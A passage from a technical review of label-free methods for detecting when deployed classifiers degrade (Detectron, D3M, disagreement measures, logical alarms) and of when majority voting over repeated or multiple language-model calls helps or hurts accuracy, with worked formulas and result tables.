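The entropy version averages the probabilities from the deployed and new classifiers, then tests whether the entropies of these averages are distributed differently on new and familiar inputs. It was clearly better on the heart patients. On the slides, ordinary disagreement detected the shift hardly more often than it raised false alarms, while Detectron detected it almost every time from only ten slides.

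But all three shifts were harmful, so these tests don't show how often Detectron would flag a harmless one. The 5% limit applies only when the data haven't changed. Detectron also requires the hospital to keep the original training data, which may include private records, and to train new classifiers for every batch.

Detectron's training objective also has a flaw. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising it can fail to produce the greatest possible disagreement. For example, if the deployed model is right about a kind of input that, after weighting, counts four times as much in the new batch as in the training data, the classifier Detectron trains should contradict the deployed model on that input. But with ten classes, the objective is minimised when the classifier gives the deployed model's answer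 a probability of 0.20 and divides the other 0.80 equally among the remaining nine classes, or about 0.09 each. The deployed model's answer is still the most probable, so the classifier agrees with it.

With two classes, the other answer gets the whole 0.80, so the problem doesn't arise. Marchant and colleagues' corrected objective detects harmful shifts more often, but it makes no difference in two-class tasks, such as those involving the slides and the heart patients.

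### D3M: sampling instead of retraining

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, designed D3M, a three-stage method, to work without the training data and without any training after deployment.

In the first, the developer trains a network whose last layer outputs a probability distribution over the raw class scores for each input, instead of one fixed set of scores. Averaging over this distribution gives the deployed model's prediction.

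The second stage measures normal disagreement. D3M takes a batch of familiar inputs, draws scores for each from its distribution, converts them to probabilities and uses those to pick a label at random. It does this 5,000 times for the batch, compares each set of labels with the deployed model's answers, and records the largest share that differ in any one set. It repeats this for 1,000 familiar batches, and the recorded shares form a reference distribution.

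After deployment, D3M computes the same number for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the number reaches, for example, the 90th percentile of the reference distribution, which should give false alarms on about 10% of familiar batches.

For example, suppose the deployed model is 90% confident about each of 20 familiar inputs. The most extreme of the 5,000 sets will usually differ from the model's answers on 8 or 9 of them. If the model's confidence falls to 80% on a new batch, the most extreme set will usually differ on 11 or 12, which could be enough to trigger an alarm.

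This example needs only the model's confidence because of how D3M draws labels. D3M is meant to sample alternative models and find the one that disagrees most, but it draws scores separately for each input, so a set of labels doesn't come from one consistent model. A temperature setting can flatten the probabilities before a label is drawn, but on every dataset except the slides it was 1, which leaves them unchanged. At that setting, the chance that a drawn label differs from the deployed model's answer is exactly one minus the model's confidence in that answer. D3M therefore responds to falling confidence and would miss a batch of confident errors.

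These are its detection rates on the same three shifts, averaged over ten training runs:

| Inputs per batch | Photographs | Slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 38% |
| 20 | 45% | 93% | 25% |
| 50 | 74% | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 200 | 99% | 100% | 99% |

Results varied greatly between runs when batches were small, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients. Nguyen and colleagues also counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on separate familiar data, and kept training until they had ten such runs. A hospital could apply the same check before deployment, but it might have to train and tune the system several times before it passed.

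The D3M paper describes D3M's performance as similar to Detectron's. The comparison favours D3M, because the paper reprints Detectron's results at a 5% false-alarm rate while allowing D3M up to 10%, and it omits Detectron's stronger entropy version. D3M's advantage is that it is much easier to run.

### Hospital patients over time and across ages

Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, a dataset they call GEMINI on their project page. The model predicted death within 14 days using about 900 features, including diagnoses and the laboratory results and vital signs from the first 48 hours after admission. D3M checked patients in batches of 200.

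In one test, the model was trained on data from before 2018 and checked in half-year steps to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so the changes over time were harmless. D3M raised few alarms, while methods that measure the distance between old and new inputs raised many.

In the other test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and then mixed in patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. As the share of older patients grew, the model performed worse and D3M raised alarms more often. The other methods also detected this harmful shift, so D3M's advantage was that it raised fewer alarms during the harmless one. The paper gives the hospital alarm rates in graphs, without exact figures.

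The age shift was also extreme. A hospital is more likely to face a gradual change that affects a few patients, and because deaths are rare, the overall error rate may barely reflect it. At a death rate of 4%, a batch of 200 patients includes about eight deaths. If the model missed six of them instead of three, its overall error rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points.

Collecting a batch also takes time. The seven hospitals together admitted about 18,000 patients in the first half of 2018, or roughly 14 per hospital per day. One hospital would need about two weeks to collect a batch of 200, and by then it would already know the outcomes of the first patients. An alarm is more useful for outcomes that take months or years to become known.

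### What D3M's guarantee assumes

Nguyen and colleagues prove limits on false alarms and missed shifts for an idealised version of D3M. This version finds the model that disagrees most with the deployed one, among all models of a given type whose error on familiar data is below a set threshold. The real version only approximates that search. The proofs cover two-class tasks under covariate shift.

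They define a shift as harmful if at least one of these acceptable models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on familiar data. If no such model exists, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen level, no matter how many new inputs the hospital checks.

Meeting this definition does not mean that the deployed model has lost accuracy, since it may be right about the new inputs even if other models disagree. When accuracy does fall, an acceptable model that disagrees more must exist, provided the true rule is one of the models considered, because the true rule disagrees with the deployed model on every error.

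The paper offers a proof to close this gap, but the proof's condition can't be met. The proof assumes that no event's probability differs by more than κ between the old and new populations, and requires the rate at which two models disagree to rise by at least 2κ. But disagreement is itself an event, so its rate can't rise by more than κ. The guarantee is therefore about disagreement, and whether disagreement indicates lower accuracy still has to be tested by experiment.

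Even the idealised version can miss a shift that is harmful by its own definition, because it compares only the greatest disagreement on each population. Suppose one acceptable model disagrees with the deployed one on 12% of familiar inputs and 9% of new ones, while another disagrees on 2% of familiar inputs and 10% of new ones. The second model's disagreement has risen fivefold, but the maximum has fallen from 12% to 10%, so there is no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues show that a more accurate deployed model makes such misses less likely, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy on familiar data while disagreeing with it there.

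### Comparing whole probability distributions

Disagreement can also help the hospital estimate how much worse the model has become, which an alarm alone doesn't show. The estimate may improve if it uses the models' probabilities and not just their top answers.

Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023), in *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, compared several ways to do so. The Hellinger distance between two predictions p and q is √(1 − Σ √(p(c) q(c))), summed over the classes c. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that share no possible answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two predictions is the same as the epistemic part of the entropy decomposition described earlier. Here are three pairs of models answering a yes-or-no question:

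| Probabilities of "yes" | Top answers | Hellinger distance | Jensen–Shannon, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.55 | Same | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Different | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | Different | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Counting top answers treats the last two pairs as equally divided, although the predictions within one of those pairs are nearly identical. It also misses the large difference in the first pair, where one model is almost certain and the other is close to guessing.

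Schirmer and colleagues used these measures to forecast errors on corrupted images. Their method relies on a pattern that earlier researchers had found across many models. Plotting each pair's disagreement on shifted data against its disagreement on familiar data often gives a straight line, and plotting the models' errors the same way gives nearly the same line. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labels, so anyone can fit the disagreement line and use it to forecast a model's error on shifted data from its error on familiar data. For example, if disagreement on shifted data is one percentage point more than twice the disagreement on familiar data, a model with 6% error on familiar data should have about 13% error on shifted data.

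They tested 19 networks, which form 171 pairs, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In 22 combinations of corruption and severity, the disagreements lay very close to a line by every measure. Hellinger distance gave the most accurate forecasts in 17 of these. For slight fog on CIFAR-10, its forecast was off by 0.7% of the true value, while the forecast from counting top answers was off by 2.3%.

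Those 22 combinations, out of 180, mostly involved mild corruptions. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, counting top answers did better, with a median forecasting error of 8.1% against 10.2% for Hellinger distance and 16.6% for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Users can check without labels whether the disagreements form a line before trusting a forecast, but the check needs a large collection of models. The line also became less reliable when the models were poorly calibrated.

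The percentages don't all describe the same quantity either, because each measure forecasts its own kind of error. Hellinger distance, for example, forecasts the average distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer. A hospital that wants the share of wrong predictions would still need to convert that figure.

Schirmer and colleagues also used disagreement to separate corrupted images from clean ones. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, a corrupted image had a higher Hellinger disagreement than a clean one 83.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for top-answer disagreement. But using one network's confidence alone gave 82.9%. As in Abe and colleagues' experiments, comparing models added little information beyond each model's own uncertainty.

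### Trees that can't relearn

Systems that learn continuously from a stream of data, such as card payments or sensor readings, often use ensembles of incremental decision trees, which add a new branch once enough data support it. In *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*, Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement could detect changes in such streams.

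Their method splits each batch of data into two consecutive parts and makes two copies of the ensemble. It labels each part with the ensemble's answers, flips those labels, and trains one copy on each part. It then measures how often each pair of members disagrees within each copy. The method raises an alarm if these disagreements are distributed differently in the two copies, because the two parts then probably come from different conditions.

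They compared ensembles of 100 trees with ensembles of 100 small neural networks on artificial streams of 90,000 items, each with five changes. The table gives the average number of items before a sudden change was detected, followed by the number of false alarms. The last column is for HDDM-A, a standard detector that monitors actual errors and therefore needs labels.

| Stream | Neural networks | Trees | Detector with labels |
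|---|---|---|---|
| Moving clusters (RBF2) | 910 / 4 | 2,840 / 12 | 1,781 / 8 |
| Moving boundary (SEA1) | 980 / 0 | 1,775 / 6 | 257 / 3 |
| Ten features (Hyp0) | 685 / 1 | 1,400 / 17 | 33 / 2 |
| Ten features (Hyp1) | 490 / 0 | 2,000 / 18 | 61 / 2 |

The trees were slower than the networks on all four streams and raised many more false alarms. On the last stream they produced 18 false alarms for five real changes.

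Sá Neves and colleagues attribute this to the trees' rigidity. A network can adjust all its weights in response to flipped labels, so the effect of those labels depends on how well they fit what it has already learned. An incremental tree mostly keeps its old branches and adds new ones slowly. A small batch of flipped labels barely changes it, so the disagreement between trees reflects earlier data more than the new batch.

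Decision trees can work for this kind of alarm. Detectron worked well on the heart patients with gradient-boosted trees, but Ginsberg and colleagues trained new trees for every batch instead of modifying old ones. A hospital that wants to use such an alarm should therefore check that its models can learn to disagree in the time available. The streaming results come only from artificial data, so the size of the difference on real streams is unknown.

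### Alarms based on logic alone

The alarms described so far depend on training or reference data. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) propose one that needs only the classifiers' answers. For a task with two labels, it requires every classifier to be right on more than half the items of each label. It then checks whether any possible answer key would let all of them meet that requirement. If none would, at least one classifier must be failing it.

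Their example has three language models grading 281 answers to arithmetic problems as correct or incorrect. The number of answers that each grader marked incorrect limits the situations in which it could have met the requirement:

| Grader | Answers marked incorrect | Could pass only if the number truly incorrect was |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | More than 11 |
| Mistral Large | 27 | Fewer than 54 |
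| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | More than 187 |

Mistral Large marked only 27 answers incorrect, so it could have caught more than half of the incorrect answers only if there were fewer than 54. GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 answers correct, so it could have recognised more than half of the correct answers only if there were fewer than 94, which would mean more than 187 were incorrect. These conditions can't both hold, so Mistral Large missed at least half of the incorrect answers, GPT-4 Turbo missed at least half of the correct ones, or both.

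Both classifiers failed this requirement. Mistral Large identified 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo identified 21 of the 44 correct ones. But GPT-4 Turbo classified 83% of all the answers correctly, so a classifier can fail this requirement and still be right about most answers.

Two classifiers trigger the alarm when the number of items they assign to one of the labels differs by about half the test items or more. Here the difference was 207 out of 281. In a batch of 200 hospital patients, one model would have to predict at least 100 more deaths than the other. If only eight patients die, a model could miss all eight without triggering the alarm.

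Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that outside information makes the alarm more sensitive. If the hospital knows that at least six of the 200 patients died, a model that predicted only three deaths must have missed at least half of them, whatever the other models predicted.

Comparing totals also misses cases where two classifiers give each label the same number of times but to different items. Suppose both answer "yes" to half the items but never agree. Their totals are identical, but exactly one is right on each item, so they can't both be right on more than half the items of each label. Detecting this requires counting how often each pair of answers occurs together. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this stronger version and extends the method to three labels.

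*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 and a panel of people judged which of two chatbot answers was better, or whether they tied, in 25 comparisons. The totals alone prove that the two judges can't both be right more than half the time on every label. The paper reports that the same proof works for any accuracy requirement above 46%. Random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time, so this doesn't show that either judge was worse than chance.

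The logical alarm has no false positives, provided that the items have right answers. But it can't identify which classifier is failing or detect classifiers that give the same wrong answers.

### Checking cases that raise no alarm

Shared errors are also a problem for the statistical alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses comparing a deployed model with a separately built challenger. If both learned from the same biased data, a change in the right answers can affect them equally, and their disagreement stays low. Retraining the challenger can also take weeks or months, so it may be out of date when the change occurs.

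The remedy is to obtain some labels. For hospitals that use an automated judge to check a clinical AI system, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends rescoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, which can reveal changes in the judge. It also recommends having clinicians review new cases, because the old ones may no longer resemble current patients. The review should include both outputs that the judge accepted and outputs that it rejected.

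If doctors check 100 randomly chosen cases from batches that raised no disagreement alarm and find no errors, the error rate in such batches could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For a rare outcome such as death, a random sample of that size might include only four patients who died, so the hospital should review extra cases from its high-risk groups.

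## One language model asked many times

A developer can build an ensemble from a single language model by asking it the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Many papers call this technique self-consistency, but it is unrelated to the self-consistency score for retrained models. Whether the technique helps depends on how the model's success rate varies from question to question.

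Suppose each call answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability q, independently of the other calls. A majority vote of three calls is then right with probability q³ + 3q²(1−q) = 3q² − 2q³, as with three separate models. This is higher than q when q is above 0.5 and lower when q is below 0.5, so voting favours the model's more common answer whether or not that answer is right.

Two hypothetical systems, D and E, both have 60% average accuracy. D has q = 0.6 on every question. E has q = 0.95 on half the questions and q = 0.25 on the other half.

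| System | One call | Three votes | Unlimited votes | Two calls both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 64.8% | 100% | 52% |
| E | 60% | 57.5% | 50% | 76.5% |

Three votes raise E's accuracy on the easy half from 95% to 99.3% but lower it on the hard half from 25% to 15.6%, so its overall accuracy falls. With unlimited votes, E gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong.

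The last column shows that two calls per question are enough to tell the systems apart. Both calls are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1−q)². The sum of these is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, for D. For E it is 90.5% on the easy half and 62.5% on the hard half, which averages 76.5%.

Agreement alone doesn't show whether voting helps. A model with a 5% chance of answering each question correctly can agree with itself as often as one with a 95% chance, so testing whether voting helps also requires knowing the correct answers.

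### When more calls lower accuracy

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could rise and then fall as they added votes. In one of their datasets, AVERITEC, the model checks factual claims by choosing one of four verdicts. On one claim, a single call was right 67% of the time, so adding votes made the right verdict more likely to win. Adding votes had the opposite effect on another claim, where a single call chose the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the gains from adding votes exceeded the losses at first, but later the losses were larger and accuracy fell.

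*When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) works out every shape that the curve of accuracy against number of votes can take for yes-or-no questions. Its examples include five mixes of questions that all start at 75%:

| Mix of questions | 1 call | 3 | 5 | 7 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 with q = 1, 1/4 with q = 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2/3 with q = 1, 1/3 with q = 0.25 | 75.0% | 71.9% | 70.1% | 69.0% | 66.7% |
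| 7/10 with q = 0.9, 3/10 with q = 0.4 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 70.0% |
| 7/12 with q = 1, 5/24 with q = 0.6, 5/24 with q = 0.2 | 75.0% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 79.2% |
| 24/49 with q = 1, 25/49 with q = 0.51 | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 100% |

The reversals come from the formula for adding two calls. Going from 2n+1 calls to 2n+3 changes the chance of a right answer by

C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1−q)]ⁿ⁺¹ × (2q−1)

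where C(2n+1, n+1) is the number of ways to choose n+1 of the 2n+1 calls. The last factor is positive when q is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so each question moves in only one direction. The middle factor shrinks quickly as n grows unless q is close to 0.5, so those questions decide what later votes do.

In the third mix, going from one call to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the questions with q = 0.9 and lowers it by 4.8 points on those with q = 0.4. Going from five calls to seven raises accuracy by only 0.6 points on the easier questions and lowers it by 2.8 points on the harder ones.

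In practice, extra votes may seldom reduce accuracy on the benchmarks where developers use voting most. According to *Best-of-∞*, accuracy rises with the number of votes, with a few exceptions. Its main example, the open model GPT-OSS-20B, was more accurate with 100 votes than with 10 on all four mathematics and science benchmarks tested.

Voting over repeated samples can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less likely to answer most questions correctly. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with at least 64 samples per question. Voting over 64 samples raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

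Those percentages count every loss equally, so a question that falls from 2% to 0% counts as much as the worst one, which fell by 47 points. After 64 votes the models were right only about a third of the time, so their most common answer was wrong on most questions, and voting tends to reinforce that answer. The average still rose because a few questions gained as much as 70 points.

When a question has more than two options, the accuracy of voting depends on how the wrong answers are spread, because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. Suppose a model answers a three-option question correctly 40% of the time. If all its errors go to one wrong option, a vote over three answers is right 35.2% of the time, and accuracy approaches zero as more answers are added. If its errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, a vote over three answers is right 42.4%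 of the time, with ties broken at random, and accuracy approaches 100% as more answers are added.

### What two labelled calls determine

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how much someone can learn about voting from two calls per question on a test set with known answers. The share of calls that are right, μ, estimates the average of q, and the share of questions on which both calls are right, ν, estimates the average of q².

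Three-vote accuracy is the average of 3q² − 2q³, so it also depends on the average of q³. Two calls don't determine that average, but they limit it, which gives exact bounds on three-vote accuracy:

- lowest possible = ν + 2(μ−ν)² / (1−μ)
- highest possible = 3ν − 2ν² / μ

For System D, μ is 0.6 and ν is 0.36, and both bounds equal 64.8%. For System E, ν is 0.4825, and the bounds are 55.2% and 67.1%. E would reach the upper bound if it always failed on a quarter of the questions and had q = 0.80 on the rest. It would fall to the lower bound if it always succeeded on 43% and had q = 0.29 on the rest. Two calls therefore distinguish E from D, but they don't show whether three votes would raise or lower E's accuracy.

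The gap between the bounds is 2μ(1−μ)ρ(1−ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two calls being right. Neither μ(1−μ) nor ρ(1−ρ) can exceed 1/4, so the gap is at most 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. System E's gap of 12 points is close to this maximum.

Three votes are guaranteed to beat one call if, when each question is asked twice, the share of questions with exactly one right call is more than twice the share with two wrong calls. D passes this test, with 48% against 16%. E fails it, with 23.5% against 28.3%, so three votes may or may not beat one call there.

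For larger votes, Liu uses a quadratic curve, a + bq + cq². If the curve is at or above the vote's accuracy at every q, its average over the questions is at least the vote's average accuracy. The curve's average is a + bμ + cν, which the two calls determine. The upper bound is the lowest average among such curves, and the lower bound is the highest average among curves that are at or below the vote's accuracy at every q. Liu proves that μ and ν alone can't give narrower bounds.

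These bounds can become very wide. With unlimited votes, System E's accuracy could be anywhere from 36.5% to 83.5%, because a question's final result depends on whether its q is above or below 0.5, and two calls provide little evidence about that.

For example, suppose one model has a 51% chance of answering any question correctly on a single call (q = 0.51) and another has a 49% chance (q = 0.49). With a majority vote over three calls, they get 51.5% and 48.5% of questions right. As the number of votes grows without limit, their accuracies approach 100% and 0%. Two calls on each of 1,000 questions could easily be too few to tell the models apart, because the standard error of each model's measured single-call accuracy would be about 1.1 percentage points.

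Someone who can run a third labelled call can measure three-vote accuracy directly, so the method saves only a little for small votes. It is more useful for showing that larger votes must help, or that they can't help enough to justify the extra calls.

### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Liu tested three small models on two tasks. QQP asks whether two questions are duplicates, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. Each model answered 8,192 examples per task five times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how random its answers are. These are five of the eighteen combinations, with accuracy and correlation taken from the first two calls and the gain from all five:

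| Task | Model | Temperature | One-call accuracy | Correlation between calls | Gain from five votes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| QQP | Llama 3.1-8B | 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +2.57 |
| QNLI | Llama 3.1-8B | 0.2 | 80.7% | 0.88 | +0.08 |
| QNLI | Phi-4-mini | 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.98 |
| QNLI | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | −0.03 |

Voting helped most where the correlation was low. It also reversed the ranking of two models on QNLI. Phi at high temperature was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama at low temperature when measured over all five calls, but 1.04 points more accurate after five votes.

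The setting that gains most from voting isn't necessarily the best choice. Raising Llama's temperature on QQP increased the gain from voting, but five votes at high temperature still reached only about 63%, less than a single call at low temperature.

The bounds were most informative for Qwen. A majority vote over three calls can change accuracy, compared with a single call, by at most half the rate at which two calls disagree. Qwen's first two QNLI calls disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 examples. At that rate, voting could change accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, or 0.46 after allowing for sampling error and the number of settings tested. This limit can be calculated from two calls, and it was small enough to show that a third was not worth paying for.

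Liu also fixed two procedures in advance and tried them on new examples. In one, Phi answered QNLI questions at high temperature, with the wording of the prompt chosen at random for each call. From the first two calls, Liu established that three votes would add at least 0.72 points. With a third call on 1,024 of the examples, voting raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, a gain of 4.65 points. But a single call with a fixed, direct prompt got 84.3% of the same examples right. Much of the gain from voting therefore only recovered accuracy that had been lost by varying the prompt.

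All of this assumes that calls on the same question are independent, which would not be true if a server stored and reused answers. When Liu simulated such reuse on 128 school maths problems, the first two calls always agreed, so the bounds became a single value. The actual accuracy of larger votes differed from that value by up to 0.78 points.

### Split answers as a reason to abstain or retry

Even without labels, the spread of a model's answers to the same question can indicate which ones to distrust. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) calls this spread answer instability and measures it as the entropy of five sampled answers. Five identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits, a four-to-one split 0.72 and a three-to-two split 0.97.

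They gave 130 prompts to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes 520 cases. The prompts were school maths problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a rule to follow, such as writing a sentence without any digits. Their error counts give this outcome breakdown:

| | Most common answer right | Most common answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 381 | 40 |
| Split | 38 | 61 |

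The error rate was 9.5% when all five answers agreed and 61.6% when they didn't. Abstaining whenever the answers differed would leave 81% of cases answered and raise accuracy from 80.6% across all cases to 90.5% on those answered. Also answering when four of the five agreed would raise coverage to 94.2%, with 84.2% accuracy.

The overall figures make the signal look stronger than it was on ordinary questions. A wrong case had higher entropy than a right one (counting ties as half) 96% of the time on the rule-following prompts, but only 66% of the time on multiple choice and 68% on maths. For the rule-following prompts, the recorded "answer" was whether the output obeyed the rule, so entropy measured how much correctness itself varied. Anyone with the program that checks the rule could find those errors directly.

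Arana and colleagues also asked again with an instruction to reason step by step. Retrying only the split cases raised accuracy to 92.3%, and retrying everything raised it to 100% but used 29% more tokens (the units of text that models process). They acknowledge that the new instruction may explain part of the gain. The 100% is also surprising, since one of the models had got only 60% of the multiple-choice questions right. They attribute it partly to tasks that were already nearly solved, but a score of 100% also requires every answer on the hard tasks to be right.

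Agreement was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer in Bahuguna's experiments. On the questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%, which was worse than on Llama's low-agreement questions. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepts the most common of eight answers if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64 answers. For Qwen, the rule used 37% fewer samples than always voting over 64 and scored 36.8%, against 36.9%.

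The two studies probably differ largely because Bahuguna's questions were harder for the models. Arana and colleagues' models were right about four times in five, so a repeated answer was usually right, while Bahuguna's were right about one time in three.

Bahuguna also looked at the probability Qwen gave to the letter of its chosen option. In samples that contradicted the majority, the chosen letter was usually hundreds of millions of times more probable than the next best. Across the whole test, very high confidence was somewhat more common among right answers than wrong ones, but this was not true among different answers to the same question. Confidence could therefore help a little in choosing which questions to skip, but not in choosing between answers.

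Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. *Best-of-∞* keeps sampling until the leading answer is very likely to be the model's most common one. On a set of maths problems, this method needed an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed hundred. *BARS* (2026) adds the option of refusing a question when the answers so far suggest it is too hard to settle within the budget. Both methods look for the model's most common answer, which may be wrong.

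### Rules that overturn the majority

Other methods use extra information to choose a different answer. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 samples per question from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Their method assigns part of each group's weight to the group's most common answer, and a larger part if its eight samples agree. It transfers the rest to groups whose written reasoning is similar, and repeats the process with the transferred weight until all of it is assigned to answers.

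On one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The six had reasoned similarly, while the ten had little in common. The ten passed more than half of their delegated weight to the six, and the right answer won by 8.94 to 7.06.

On 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, delegation got 42.2% right, compared with 40.7% for a majority vote of the groups. Choosing perfectly among the groups' answers would have given 44.7%. However, the comparison counted every tied vote as wrong, while delegation could break ties, so part of the gain may come from questions that even a random tie-break would sometimes get right.

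Several other ideas failed. Sakai and colleagues asked the model how likely its own answers were to be true, but the quarter of groups it rated highest were right only 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% for all groups. Giving more weight to consistent groups also made results worse on questions where the groups with the wrong answer were more consistent. On a sample of 100 questions, the researchers tried two ways of detecting such cases without labels, and neither beat the best single rule.

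*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measured how much any method could gain by choosing among existing samples. Three reasoning models answered 150 competition maths questions 16 times each. The majority was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7% of the time. When the majority was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing would fail in the other 57% of those cases.

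They then collected eight more responses and replaced the majority answer only if enough of those agreed on a different one. They counted corrected errors and new errors separately. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything and usually confirmed the original vote. When that vote was wrong, the new responses most often failed to agree on any answer.

Asking the model to write programs and then running them worked better. Requiring at least five of the eight programs to agree corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. Requiring six corrected slightly fewer, 2.59, and introduced none. These results come from few cases, however, and when all eight programs had to agree, the answer changed on only eight different questions. Help from a more accurate model also corrected errors, but the combination was not clearly better than that model alone.

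### The same wrong answer every time

In 40 of Arana and colleagues' cases, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times, so no threshold on instability could have caught the error. These cases made up 40% of all the errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model gives a wrong answer when it always picks the most probable next word, and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer.

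Taking more samples would not reveal such errors, because it only measures more precisely how often the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right. Five identical answers show, at 95% confidence, that the model gives that answer at least 55% of the time, and 15 identical answers raise this lower bound to 82%.

Labelled test questions can show how often a model gets the same question wrong on every call. Catching such an error in use requires a check that doesn't rely on repeated calls to that model, such as a calculation, a trusted source or another model that doesn't make the same mistake.

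## Panels of different language models

A panel of different language models can correct a mistake only if enough of its members don't make it. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models chose a wrong option, they chose the same one 87% of the time on average. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

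Still, only four of the 15 models beat the majority vote, and the average accuracy across all 15 was 74.6%. But if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively know almost all the answers and that voting fails to recover them. The figure is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on about 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

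### The effective number of votes

Correlation between members' errors reduces the information in a vote, and a short calculation shows by how much. Suppose each of N members is right with probability p, and the correlation between any two members being right is r. If we count a right vote as 1 and a wrong vote as 0, each vote has variance p(1−p), and any two votes have covariance r × p(1−p). Adding up the N variances and N(N−1) covariances and dividing by N² gives

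variance of the share of right votes = p(1−p)(1 + (N−1)r) / N

For n independent members, the variance would be p(1−p)/n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

This n is the effective number of votes. Nine members with r = 0.44 are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or 1.99 votes. Adding members with the same correlation cannot raise the number above 1/r, which is 2.3 here.

The formula describes how much the vote share varies, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. In an invented example, two panels of three models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Every member is right on 70 questions, and any two members of a panel are both wrong on 15, so r is 0.29 and each panel is worth 1.9 independent votes.

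| Panel | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 40 | 45 | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| G | 50 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 65 |

Panel F never has exactly two members wrong on the same question, so its vote is wrong only when all its members are. Panel G has fewer questions that every member gets wrong, but two wrong members often outvote the third. The panels have identical accuracy and correlation figures but different outcome breakdowns.

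### Nine judges worth two votes

Developers often use panels of language models to judge other models' outputs. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the effective number of votes for nine models from 2024 or 2025, made by seven developers, on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains some events. For these three tasks, the right answer was the most common label from 100 people. In RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

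| Task | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
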